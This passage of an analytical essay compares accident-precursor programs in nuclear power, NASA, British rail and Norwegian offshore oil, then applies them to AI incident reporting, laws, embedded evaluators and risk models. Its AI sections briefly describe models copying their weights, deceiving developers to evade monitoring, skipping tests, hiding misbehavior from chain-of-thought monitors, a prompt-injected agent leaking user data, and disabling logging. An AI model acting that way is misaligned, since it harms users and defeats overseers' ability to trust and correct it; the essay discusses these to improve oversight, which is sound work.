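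Suppose, for illustration, that the surviving line had a 20 percent chance of failing, and that all four cores would have melted if it did. There would then have been an 80 percent chance of no melts and a 20 percent chance of four at once. Scoring the reactors one at a time gives each 0.2, for a total of 0.8 expected melts. That total is correct, but it makes the event look like four separate close calls.

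The separate scores may also be too low, because a model of one reactor can include help from neighboring units. Crews can borrow power from the next unit's diesel generator or call over its staff only if that unit isn't in the same trouble. At Daiichi, an explosion at one reactor damaged the temporary cables and hoses that workers had laid to save others. No single-reactor model, however detailed, includes a sequence in which an accident at one reactor prevents workers from saving another.

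### Is early warning a fair test?

Defenders of the program can reply that it was not designed to give early warning, which is the job of inspectors and plant engineers. The objectives that Reyes listed in 2005 do not include it. Careful analysis also takes time. The Davis-Besse score relied on pump tests that NRC staff evaluated in January 2004 and on a study of the metal finished that June, so nobody could have calculated it in 2002.

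This reply is convincing for Davis-Besse, because a program that works from reported events could not have scored a cavity hidden under boric acid, and the people who didn't clean and inspect the reactor vessel head were responsible for the failure. It is mostly convincing for Fukushima, because TEPCO had a direct estimate of the danger and did not act on it in time.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Wheatley and colleagues write that all major accidents had forerunner events. But the program's first study found 169 precursors in an eleven-year period with one core melt. With that many, somebody looking back can usually find one that resembles the accident, and the others looked just as much like warnings when they happened. The 1977 event is stronger evidence than most because it matched the accident, including the operators' mistake, and engineers had warned about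 it before the accident.

The reply is weakest for Three Mile Island. The Lewis group wanted analysts to study precursors as they appeared, which implies finishing soon enough to act on the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now finishes its analyses much faster, and it publishes each one and sends it to the plant where the event happened. But engineers at other plants must still notice that the analysis applies to them, and the 1977 lesson was lost at that step.

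A completeness check requires less than a forecast, because analysts only have to see whether the models of similar plants could represent an event that has already happened somewhere. Abbott, Bickel and Kastenberg did this for the 1977 event within about six months of Udall's request, using a telephone survey and mostly published data. They noted that anyone could have done the same before the accident, and that the only thing missing was an event tree for the right kind of reactor.

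## Precursor programs in other countries and industries

Abbott, Bickel and Kastenberg checked after Three Mile Island whether a risk model built for one kind of reactor could represent an event at another kind. German analysts have since done a similar check using events from abroad. At several foreign plants, one phase of the electricity supply had failed without tripping the protective equipment, as happened at Byron in 2012. GRS, which analyzes reactor safety for the German government, warned in 2013 that such faults, which the German risk models did not include, could be relevant to every German plant.

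Babst, Gänssmantel and Wielenberg (2016) of GRS describe the case in *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses*. They thought modelers could add the faults with considerable work, and their first assessment suggested the added risk could matter. GRS did not need a score or an incident in Germany to find this gap.

Some schemes, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System that NASA runs for American pilots and controllers, collect near misses without mapping them onto a risk model. The programs below all use a model, but they differ in how they handle events that do not fit it.

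### Who does the scoring in Europe

European programs mostly follow the method in *Precursor Analyses* (2004), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The method combines a traditional investigation of an event's root causes with a calculation on a PRA (which Europeans usually call a PSA). Combining them helps check whether the PRA is complete, because an investigator who starts from the broken equipment can find a cause that the PRA lacks.

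Countries divide the work differently. In France, the utility EDF has scored its own events since the mid-1990s, and the safety institute IRSN has added investigations of particular events. EDF runs standardized series of reactors with standardized PRAs, so a single correction or omission can affect the models of many plants. In Belgium, both the utility and the regulatory body Bel V analyze events. A guide from ETSON, a network of European technical safety organizations, describes this double review as the general pattern, in which the utility analyzes events first and the regulator's side then makes its own assessment.

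Switzerland's regulator requires plants to assess reportable events using their own full-scope PRAs, and to report each year on how the plant's risk varied, including the effect of planned outages. The people who discover that an event doesn't fit the model therefore work closely with those who maintain it. In the United States, the NRC usually makes that discovery and has to pass it on to the plant's owner. But Swiss plants have no more to gain than American ones from finding a new accident sequence that could melt the core.

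Wheatley and colleagues report that the PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, including heavy rain, a solar storm and a plugged water intake. Its documentation runs to more than 10,000 pages, and they say that only highly specialized experts can attempt to understand such models fully. A longer list of initiating events leaves fewer events out of the model, but it also makes a missing link between two parts of the model harder to notice.

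Finland's regulator uses much lower thresholds than the NRC. Its most serious class starts at one in ten million, and another class covers events down to one in 100 million. The lower thresholds include more events, but an event on an accident sequence missing from the risk model could still score below any threshold.

The survey by Babst and colleagues covers these countries and Spain, whose regulator closely follows the American method. It gives no count, for any country, of events missing from the PRAs, so the best figures are still American. Wheatley and colleagues cite a count, later than the NRC's own tallies, in which the agency's models missed 30 percent of the precursors of non-negligible significance from 2000 to 2010. That is close to the 26 percent for 1993 to 2004, though the two counts may use different definitions of a missing event.

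### Low oil in cold weather

GRS published its first precursor study in 1985 and has analyzed German events for the federal regulator since 1997. Its scores are not directly comparable with American ones because GRS gives no credit for emergency measures that the crew must start by hand, and it adds up the risk of a lasting fault over the whole time the fault existed, while the NRC counts at most one year. GRS also calls an event significant at a score of 10⁻⁴, while the NRC uses 10⁻³.

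One German event shows how analysts can score something the PRA left out. A transformer in a plant's emergency power system switched itself off when the outside air was at −18°C. It held too little oil, and the oil had cooled to about 4°C because the transformer was running at low load. The gauge's uneven scale made the right oil level hard to maintain, and the plant's refilling procedures did not allow enough for cold weather. Inspections then found signs of low oil in two more transformers.

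The first transformer's failure would also have disabled one of the emergency diesel generators, because the valve for the diesel's cooling water would have stayed shut. The other two transformers did not affect the diesels in this way, but if both had also failed, two more parts of the emergency power supply would have lost their normal feed. Batteries would have lasted about two hours, which the analysts considered long enough for the crew to diagnose the problem and switch to another supply. If the crew had not done so, the reactor would have lost its feedwater and its main means of removing heat.

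| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| First transformer fails | 1 (it happened) |
| Both of the others fail | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| The crew does not restore power within two hours | 0.063 |
| The remaining safety functions fail | about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All of these | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Babst and colleagues give every figure except 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which comes from dividing their result by the other factors. The 0.5 and 0.4 are estimates for transformers that were low on oil but still working. American analysts of the 1982 and 1983 events often did not score such cases.

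The result is only twice the threshold for a precursor, so the event would barely have qualified if the crew had been half as likely to fail. The PRA would still have omitted a shared failure of these transformers. The analysts added this failure as a new cause of an initiating event already in the model, the loss of feedwater and the main heat sink. They wanted a fuller treatment that considered all eight of the plant's transformers of this type, two of which stood in a protected area, and the chance of the same failure at several reactors at once.

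Babst and colleagues say that PRAs often leave out seasonal effects. The ice at Wolf Creek in 1996 exposed a similar omission, so models in more than one country have this kind of gap.

### Walls that the models trusted

The second German example is an omission from a fire model. During a fire inspection, staff found spaces between walls and ceilings that builders should have packed with mineral wool. The building held the emergency feedwater equipment, with its duplicate trains in separate rooms. A fire in one room could have pushed hot gas and smoke through the spaces and damaged the electronics next door. In the worst case, three trains could have failed.

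The plant's fire PRA had excluded this possibility because the walls were supposed to resist fire. Nobody knew how many spaces had been left unfilled, since the owner rebuilt all of them after the discovery. The analysts therefore assumed the worst case, that none were properly sealed, and calculated a score of about 10⁻⁶ for one year. Under the German rule for lasting faults, 20 years in that state would give about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

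PRAs usually assume that passive parts of a plant, such as walls, drains and pipe supports, work as designed. Babst and colleagues mention incorrectly installed pipe anchors and overloaded roof drain connectors that let rainwater into reactor and turbine buildings. They concede that it may be difficult to develop methods for finding all the ways such parts can fail, and suggest at least a rough calculation of what would happen if one failed.

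Their most useful recommendation for completeness is that when an event doesn't fit the PRA, modelers should consider extending the PRA, or at least running a sensitivity study, whatever score the event receives. The first German screen partly works against this because one of its criteria is whether analysts can sensibly assess the event with existing methods and models. The screen could therefore remove some of the events that would show the largest gaps.

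### How NASA starts from the failure mechanism

NASA started with the NRC's process in 2007 and then changed it considerably. Its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011) explains why: anomalies had preceded the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and the agency had not understood what they implied. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) treats differences between the risk models and actual anomalies as the leading sign of a risk that engineers have underrated.

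The process begins with anomalies, meaning any unexpected behavior of the spacecraft, which gives analysts much more material than component failures alone would. They then remove cases that meet set rules, such as a fault in an instrument that plays no part in in-flight decisions or in controlling or protecting the vehicle.

Next, a team of system experts and risk analysts works out the failure mechanism, the physical process behind the anomaly. The team then generalizes it by asking where else the same mechanism could operate and how much worse it could be there. After the silt at Zion, a team using this method would have had to ask what silt could do to everything else using the same water, including the diesel generators, whether or not the PRA connected them to the pumps.

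The team gathers evidence and rates each version of the problem on two indices. The first is how likely the mechanism is to produce a failure serious enough to worry the experts. The second is how likely that failure is to lead to a severe outcome, such as the loss of the crew. The two indices together determine whether the team drops the case, tracks it for trends or sends it for risk modeling. The team makes the detailed comparison with the PRA last.

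Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe three trial sessions on the Space Shuttle between 2007 and 2009. Several of the rules that emerged were meant to keep familiarity from passing as safety:

- The team needed at least two types of evidence before it could call a failure or a severe outcome unlikely.
- Nobody could cite past flights as evidence that something would not happen, because that would tend to "normalize deviance".
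- Weak evidence could be a reason to send a case for further analysis.

In a few cases, participants in NASA's process argued that a condition must be minor because no hazard analysis existed for it. Maggio and colleagues point out that the analysis could be missing because nobody had appreciated the danger, so they changed the role of hazard analyses in the process. An event that is hard to assess can therefore rise in priority at NASA, while the American nuclear program of the early 1990s often left such an event unscored.

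The process still depends partly on the PRA, because the teams tended to use its results to grade the consequences of failures it already included. If the PRA omitted one of the routes from such a failure to an accident, the grade could be too low, for the same reason that a nuclear score could be. Generalizing also depends on knowing the mechanism, and in some cases the records did not contain enough information to identify it.

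The screening grew stricter with practice. By the third session, the rules disposed of 70 percent of the cases. The team sent 5 percent of the rest for risk modeling, down from 20 percent in the first two sessions, so only 1 or 2 percent of all the cases got that far. Part of the drop came from moving many heat shield anomalies from modeling to tracking, because NASA had introduced inspection and repair of the heat shield in orbit after the Columbia accident. The paper raises the question of how much credit to give a remedy before it has been shown to work.

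### Fixed weights on Britain's railways

Britain's railways use precursors mainly to follow a trend. The industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), maintains two models. The Safety Risk Model estimates how much risk remains on the network. The Precursor Indicator Model then tracks how the risk of train accidents changes, using more than 50 potential causes of a collision or derailment, according to RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis*. It draws on the past year's faults, errors and near misses. In simplified form:

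Index = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ

Each n is the number of precursors of one kind, and each w is the average harm from a precursor of that kind, estimated with the Safety Risk Model. A broken rail might count for more than a minor signal fault. An NRC analyst recalculates the risk for each event, but this index gives every precursor of the same kind and severity the same weight. It therefore takes much less work to calculate and is easy to update.

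The index also omits any kind of precursor that nobody has listed, because that kind has no weight. If a listed kind becomes more dangerous, the index stays too low until someone revises its weight. The British rail regulator, ORR, says both models derive their estimates of risk from historical data.

This could matter for bad weather. RSSB's *Asset integrity* reports that the index has fallen substantially over 20 years but changed little in the last five, and that infrastructure failures, which depend heavily on extreme weather, drove much of the change. If heavier rain causes more embankments to slip, the count will rise and so will the index. But if each slip also becomes more likely to derail a train, a weight based on older, milder years won't reflect that part of the increase in risk.

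RSSB updated the precursor model in 2024/25 but kept its overall function. That year the railway recorded 306 cases of trains passing a stop signal without permission, 6 percent more than the year before, and 20 potentially high-risk train accidents, the most since 2019/20. These figures show that known hazards still need attention, but not whether the list of 50 causes is complete.

### Norway's weighted near misses

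Norway's offshore oil industry uses a similar index, which grew out of a dispute in the late 1990s. Unions and authorities feared that offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while company managers claimed that safety had never been better. Vinnem (2025), who helped develop the index, recalls in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* that both sides quickly accepted the first report's figures as fact in 2001.

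Oil companies and rig owners supply data on events such as gas leaks, loss of control of a well, ships on a collision course and structural damage. Analysts weight each event by the number of deaths they would expect from it on average, given its severity and the type of installation. They add up the weights and divide by the hours worked to get an index in the unit of a fatal accident rate, deaths per 100 million working hours.

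The regulator, Havtil (2026), counted 32 near misses with the potential for a major accident in 2025, not including helicopters (its press release gives 34). They included five gas or oil leaks, 15 well incidents, one of them serious, and six cases of damage to structures or marine systems. Havtil's injury figures imply about 43 million working hours. Suppose, with invented weights, that the serious well incident had an expected toll of 0.1 deaths and each of the other 31 had 0.002:

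(0.1 + 31 × 0.002) / 43 million ≈ 0.38 deaths per 100 million hours

One incident would then account for more than 60 percent of the index. The real index also jumps when a severe event occurs, so the yearly reports include a three-year average. The count of near misses is steadier. It fell from around 100 a year shortly after 2000 to just under 40 for most of the decade after 2013.

As on the railways, an event must match a defined type before it receives a weight. The index leaves out leaks below 0.1 kilograms a second because its developers thought such leaks could not cause a major accident. Vinnem now thinks this assumption may need slight reconsideration. Because of the cutoff, a small leak that behaved unexpectedly would not enter the index.

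Besides the index, Havtil uses test results for safety equipment and a survey of offshore workers, which 6,349 people answered in 2025. These sources do not depend on the index's weights and could reveal a decline in safety that the index misses, although they would not identify the accident sequence responsible.

Both indices work partly because their definitions stay the same. Vinnem credits nearly unchanged reporting for making the trend visible over 25 years. The NRC lost that continuity when it widened its search around 2000. Adding new kinds of event helps a program find gaps in risk models but makes trends harder to see.

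### The programs compared

| Program | Who must report | What analysts map the event onto | Record of events outside the model | Who must change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear (NRC) | Plant operators, by law | The NRC's model of the plant | Counted in some years up to 2005 | The NRC for its own models, the owner for the plant's PRA |
| German nuclear (GRS) | Plant operators | A generic PRA, then a more detailed one | Individual cases described, no total | No fixed duty described; GRS recommends changes |
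| Swiss nuclear | Plant operators, who also do the scoring | The plant's own PRA | No separate count described | The operator |
| NASA | Engineers, through anomaly records | A failure mechanism, then the PRA | Yes, as an outcome of the analysis | The PRA team, at a later update |
| British rail (RSSB) | Rail companies | A list of more than 50 causes | Not in the index | RSSB |
| Norwegian offshore (Havtil) | Oil companies and rig owners | Defined types of hazard | Not in the index | Havtil, with approval from a forum of unions, employers and authorities |

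U.S. nuclear plants have an unusually strong duty to report events. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. But the duty covers only the kinds of events that someone thought to include in the rules. NASA's anomaly records include many minor oddities that no nuclear plant would have to report, so they are a better source for finding what risk models leave out.

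### Does looking for misfits find more gaps?

NASA's process goes furthest in treating the failure to map an event onto the risk model as a finding, because its stated purpose is to identify risks that are unknown or poorly understood. The German recommendation to consider changing the PRA regardless of an event's score has the same aim. The American program once came close, in its report for 1987, which identified events that analysts considered serious but had not modeled, although it did not call them precursors.

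The evidence that this approach finds more gaps is thin. NASA's three trials covered more than 150 anomalies. On the last day of the first trial, the team tried to analyze one of the cases marked for risk modeling and found that the Shuttle's PRA did not contain the scenario. This was a single attempt, and the modelers had already considered the scenario and left it out as too improbable. The team recommended that they reconsider. The Shuttle last flew in July 2011, five months before NASA published the handbook, so its later record cannot show whether the method would have caught a fatal omission.

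The German examples are stronger evidence that risk models have gaps than that finding those gaps requires a special method. Babst and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such gaps are. An American analyst scoring the transformer event would also have had to add the shared failure to the model. The two programs would have differed afterwards if the American change had applied only to that one analysis, as it did after Byron.

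The NRC found many more gaps in risk models after 2000, mainly because it widened its search. This suggests that including more kinds of events matters at least as much as how analysts handle events that don't fit the models.

A direct test would give the same events to two teams, one scoring them in the usual way and the other looking for mechanisms that the PRA lacks. None of these programs has reported such a trial, although it need not take long. NASA's teams handled an average of about 50 anomalies per session, and each session lasted three to five days. At that pace, the 141 event reports that the NRC's screen rejected in 2024 would take about three sessions.

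## Incident reports and risk models for deployed AI

The NRC could start its program within months of Three Mile Island because plants had already sent it thousands of event reports and the *Reactor Safety Study* gave analysts a model to compare them with. A similar program for AI would need both reports and a risk model. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but so far the laws mostly cover events that have already hurt somebody, and companies don't disclose most near misses. Researchers have published a few risk models with explicit steps.

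### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national regulators, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days at most, less for deaths and the widest harms | Most high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
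| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk systems, which are AI products for purposes such as hiring or migration control. Amendments to the act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). They postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so reports about those systems will probably remain scarce until the rules apply. The amendments also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose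 model, and the office will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help analysts, because one office could see both a product's failure and the record of the model it was built on.

Under the act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not meet that definition. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering near misses. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the company's control.

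California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), three require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A reactor rule that required reports only after core damage would have covered only one of the 169 precursors in the NRC program's first study.

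The fourth kind is a precursor, since it requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it is much narrower than "any failure of a safeguard". An agent (an AI system that acts on its own through tools such as a browser) could escape a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the developer might have nothing to report. The AI break-ins during security testing in 2026 raise this difficulty.

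New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader rule in June 2025. It covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and replaced the broader list with California's term. Her objection was fair, because "increased risk" is hard to apply without a risk model to measure it. The NRC avoided that problem by listing observable events, such as an automatic shutdown, and leaving the risk calculation to its analysts.

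New York's law still differs from California's mainly in its deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days and notes that the act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a federal one.

Even when an incident must be reported, the state may receive little detail about it. California's form, as Counsel Stack reproduces it from the statute, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A licensee event report, by contrast, must cover the cause of each component's failure and which other systems could have performed the same function. An analyst could not have scored the silt at Zion without such information.

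The item about internal use matters because developers run their newest models inside the company for weeks or months before release. California's law clearly covers those models. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every quarter according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These summaries are confidential and contain the company's assessment of its risk rather than a list of events. Europe's duties apply to models on the market, so it is less clear whether they cover unreleased ones.

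The definition of a frontier model could become a larger gap in reporting. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous event could involve a model below that threshold. The law allows developers to report such an event but does not require it.

California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027. That information may show how many incidents occurred, but an independent analyst could not use it to match any individual incident to a risk model.

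### Databases built from press reports

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from two other collections. Anyone can submit reports, usually news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them by incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds and sorts news articles automatically.

Both go further than the laws by including near misses. The OECD uses the word hazard for an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, which is close to the meaning of a precursor. But a journalist has to hear of the event first, and the press tends to cover well-known companies, visible harm and products that the public uses. If a monitoring system inside an AI company stopped working for a weekend, a precursor analyst would be very interested, but nobody outside the company would know. A nuclear precursor program that relied only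 on newspapers would have found the Browns Ferry fire but missed the diesel generator at Waterford.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, are voluntary and use different definitions and reporting methods, so their counts cannot simply be combined.

Neither press collection can be used to calculate an incident rate. The NRC divides its precursors by reactor-years, which it knows almost exactly. If reported incidents with AI agents double in a year while the number of tasks given to agents triples, the reported rate per task falls by a third. But if journalists also lost interest halfway through the year, the actual rate may have risen. Developers could count the tasks from their own records, but without those counts, a rise in reported AI incidents is weak evidence about risk.

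### The records needed to find a cause

A report also has to contain enough to establish what failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors are fixed parts of the agent, including its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
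- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many privileges or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain, and the other factors bring them about.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor, the failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the decision to obey the text is a cognitive error. An investigator needs the activity logs to see what the agent read and did, system documentation to see what filtering it had, and information about the tools to see why it could send the data. Public databases usually have none of these, because the logs are sensitive and developers have no duty to share them. Ezell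 and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep and give investigators on request.

The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may be the most revealing of these records. In one OpenAI evaluation, it showed an agent planning to skip the tests that its code was supposed to pass. But the same research found that penalizing such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide its misbehavior rather than stop. A developer that trains a model this way makes the record less reliable, so an analyst who later finds nothing suspicious in it would need to know how the model was trained before drawing a conclusion.

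One case resembles the hidden dependencies that dominated the NRC's list of unmodeled events. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company concluded that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. A risk model with a separate entry for each change would have missed this failure, even though it included every component.

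*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes letting other agents report problems they encounter, because companies that monitor their own agents may not see the downstream effects. The proposal includes filters against floods of spurious reports, but these could also remove unfamiliar events, as the NRC's screen may do.

### Outside evaluators and resident inspectors

Since October 2026, two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where the logs are kept. The closest counterpart in nuclear power is the resident inspector.

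Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

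OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own task and limits (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. So did Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who welcomed the choice of evaluators, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

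| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal regulation | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| Access | Equivalent to a plant employee's | Comparable to an employee's | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact | Assessors publish; OpenAI may request redactions |
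| After a bad finding | The NRC can grade it, impose penalties and order changes | Public report | Public report |

The access is similar. NRC regulations give resident inspectors access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, which is nearly the phrase Anthropic uses. The larger difference is that a reactor operator cannot end the arrangement or choose another inspector, whereas companies in an earlier METR exercise could leave without public notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with companies influenced this design. Funding raises the same concern. The NRC bills plants for inspections, but at rates set by regulation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that independent evaluation of AI has no settled funding system and no standards for access or reporting.

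Redaction has already limited what outsiders can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. This is much better than disclosing nothing, and there may be good reasons to keep training methods secret. But to judge whether an event fits a risk model, readers need the evidence more than the conclusions.

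A rule about conversations at OpenAI could be just as restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. Casual remarks from staff about odd failures are probably one of the best ways to learn of events that no monitor was built to catch.

METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) could nevertheless yield a number that the NRC's program lacks. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitors flagged 60 cases in a set of records, that METR found 40 in the same records without looking at the flags, and that 30 cases were in both lists. The monitors caught 30 of METR's 40, or three-quarters.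 If they caught the same share of everything, the total is:

60 × 40 / 30 = 80

Together the two searches found 70 different cases, so both missed about ten. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimated total will be too low if both searches overlook the same kinds of case, which is quite likely when both rely on the model's written reasoning. The result would still be a better estimate of what the screening misses than the NRC has for its 141 rejected reports.

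### A cyberattack model taken apart

Events can test a risk model only if it has steps they can match. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a general procedure in which assessors sample the space of possible hazards, trace causal chains forward from the AI system and backward from the harm, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. "Sample" is a sensible word here because the result will be incomplete. But the workbook provides only a method for building a model, and different assessors could use it to build quite different ones.

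The research group SaferAI has published a more specific example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of attack in which people use AI to break into computer systems. In outline, the expected yearly harm is:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack's chance of success depends on a series of steps, which the modelers take from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques observed in real attacks. They first estimate each factor for attackers without AI, then adjust it for attackers with AI. The steps form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item can depend on others. The modelers sample from this network many times to produce a range of results.

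The following figures are invented, and the real models have more steps:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reach the important machines | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Avoid detection long enough | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cause the damage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All of these | 0.006 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 attempts a year, AI raises the number of successful attacks from six to 20. If AI also makes attacks so cheap that attempts double, successful attacks rise to 40.

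An intrusion that defenders stop partway is a partial occurrence of this sequence, and analysts could score it as the NRC scores a precursor. Suppose intruders using AI reach the important machines before a guard notices them. The first two steps have happened, so their probabilities become 1. The guard succeeded, but by the NRC's convention the chance of avoiding detection keeps its ordinary value:

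P(damage | the first two steps) = 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

An intrusion stopped just inside the network would score 0.10, and an attempt that never got in would score 0.02.

These partial events can also test the estimates before much damage has occurred. With 2,000 attempts a year, the model predicts about 200 intrusions that reach the important machines. If investigators count 600, either attackers are making more attempts than the model assumes or the early steps are easier than it assumes. To tell which, investigators would also need to count failed attempts, which most victims never notice.

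The steps also have a shared cause that can mislead the arithmetic. Suppose half the attackers have a strong AI tool and half have a weak one. The strong tool gets in with probability 0.35 and then reaches the important machines with probability 0.80, while the weak one manages 0.05 and 0.20. The averages are still 0.20 and 0.50, as in the table, but the chance of completing both steps is:

(0.35 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) / 2 = 0.145

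Multiplying the averages gives only 0.10. Once an intruder has got in, the chance of reaching the important machines is 0.145 / 0.20, or about 0.73, because getting in is evidence of a strong tool. For the same reason, the failure of one diesel generator was evidence about its twin. A Bayesian network can represent this connection if the modelers include it.

The weakest part is the source of the adjustments for AI. A reactor analyst can look up how often diesel generators fail to start. SaferAI's modelers start with an AI model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, and ask experts what those scores imply for each step. They use the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. To produce enough values, they also use language models to simulate experts. The NRC used expert estimates as an exception, as with the vessel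 head at Davis-Besse, but the cyber models use them routinely.

Once an AI system solves nearly every task in a benchmark, scores can hardly rise further, so they are little help in judging how much more dangerous the next system is. Incident data do not have this limit, which is a good reason to use them, but they go out of date quickly. The NRC can pool decades of pump failures because pumps change slowly, while a count of intrusions using last year's AI may be a poor guide to intrusions using this year's.

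These are models of misuse, so every sequence begins with a person who wants to attack. The ATT&CK steps are broad enough to fit most intrusions already under way, so an analyst who looked only at those steps could record a good fit for an attack that started in a way the model does not include.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Developers' safety documents are harder to use in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological weapon. These frameworks describe threats, but their capability thresholds determine when a company must act. They don't set out a sequence of events with a probability at each step. A model that crosses no threshold could still contribute to an accident.

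Risk reports and safety cases come closer, because they argue from evidence that a model is acceptably safe. Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer can reach that conclusion by examining the argument, but a precursor analyst would ask what event would invalidate it.

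Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is a useful example, since it consists of four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the claims, and the events opposite them here are illustrations:

| Claim | An event that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training record in which the model earned a reward by evading a monitor |
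| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model disables its own logging |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | An attempt that staff caught in time |
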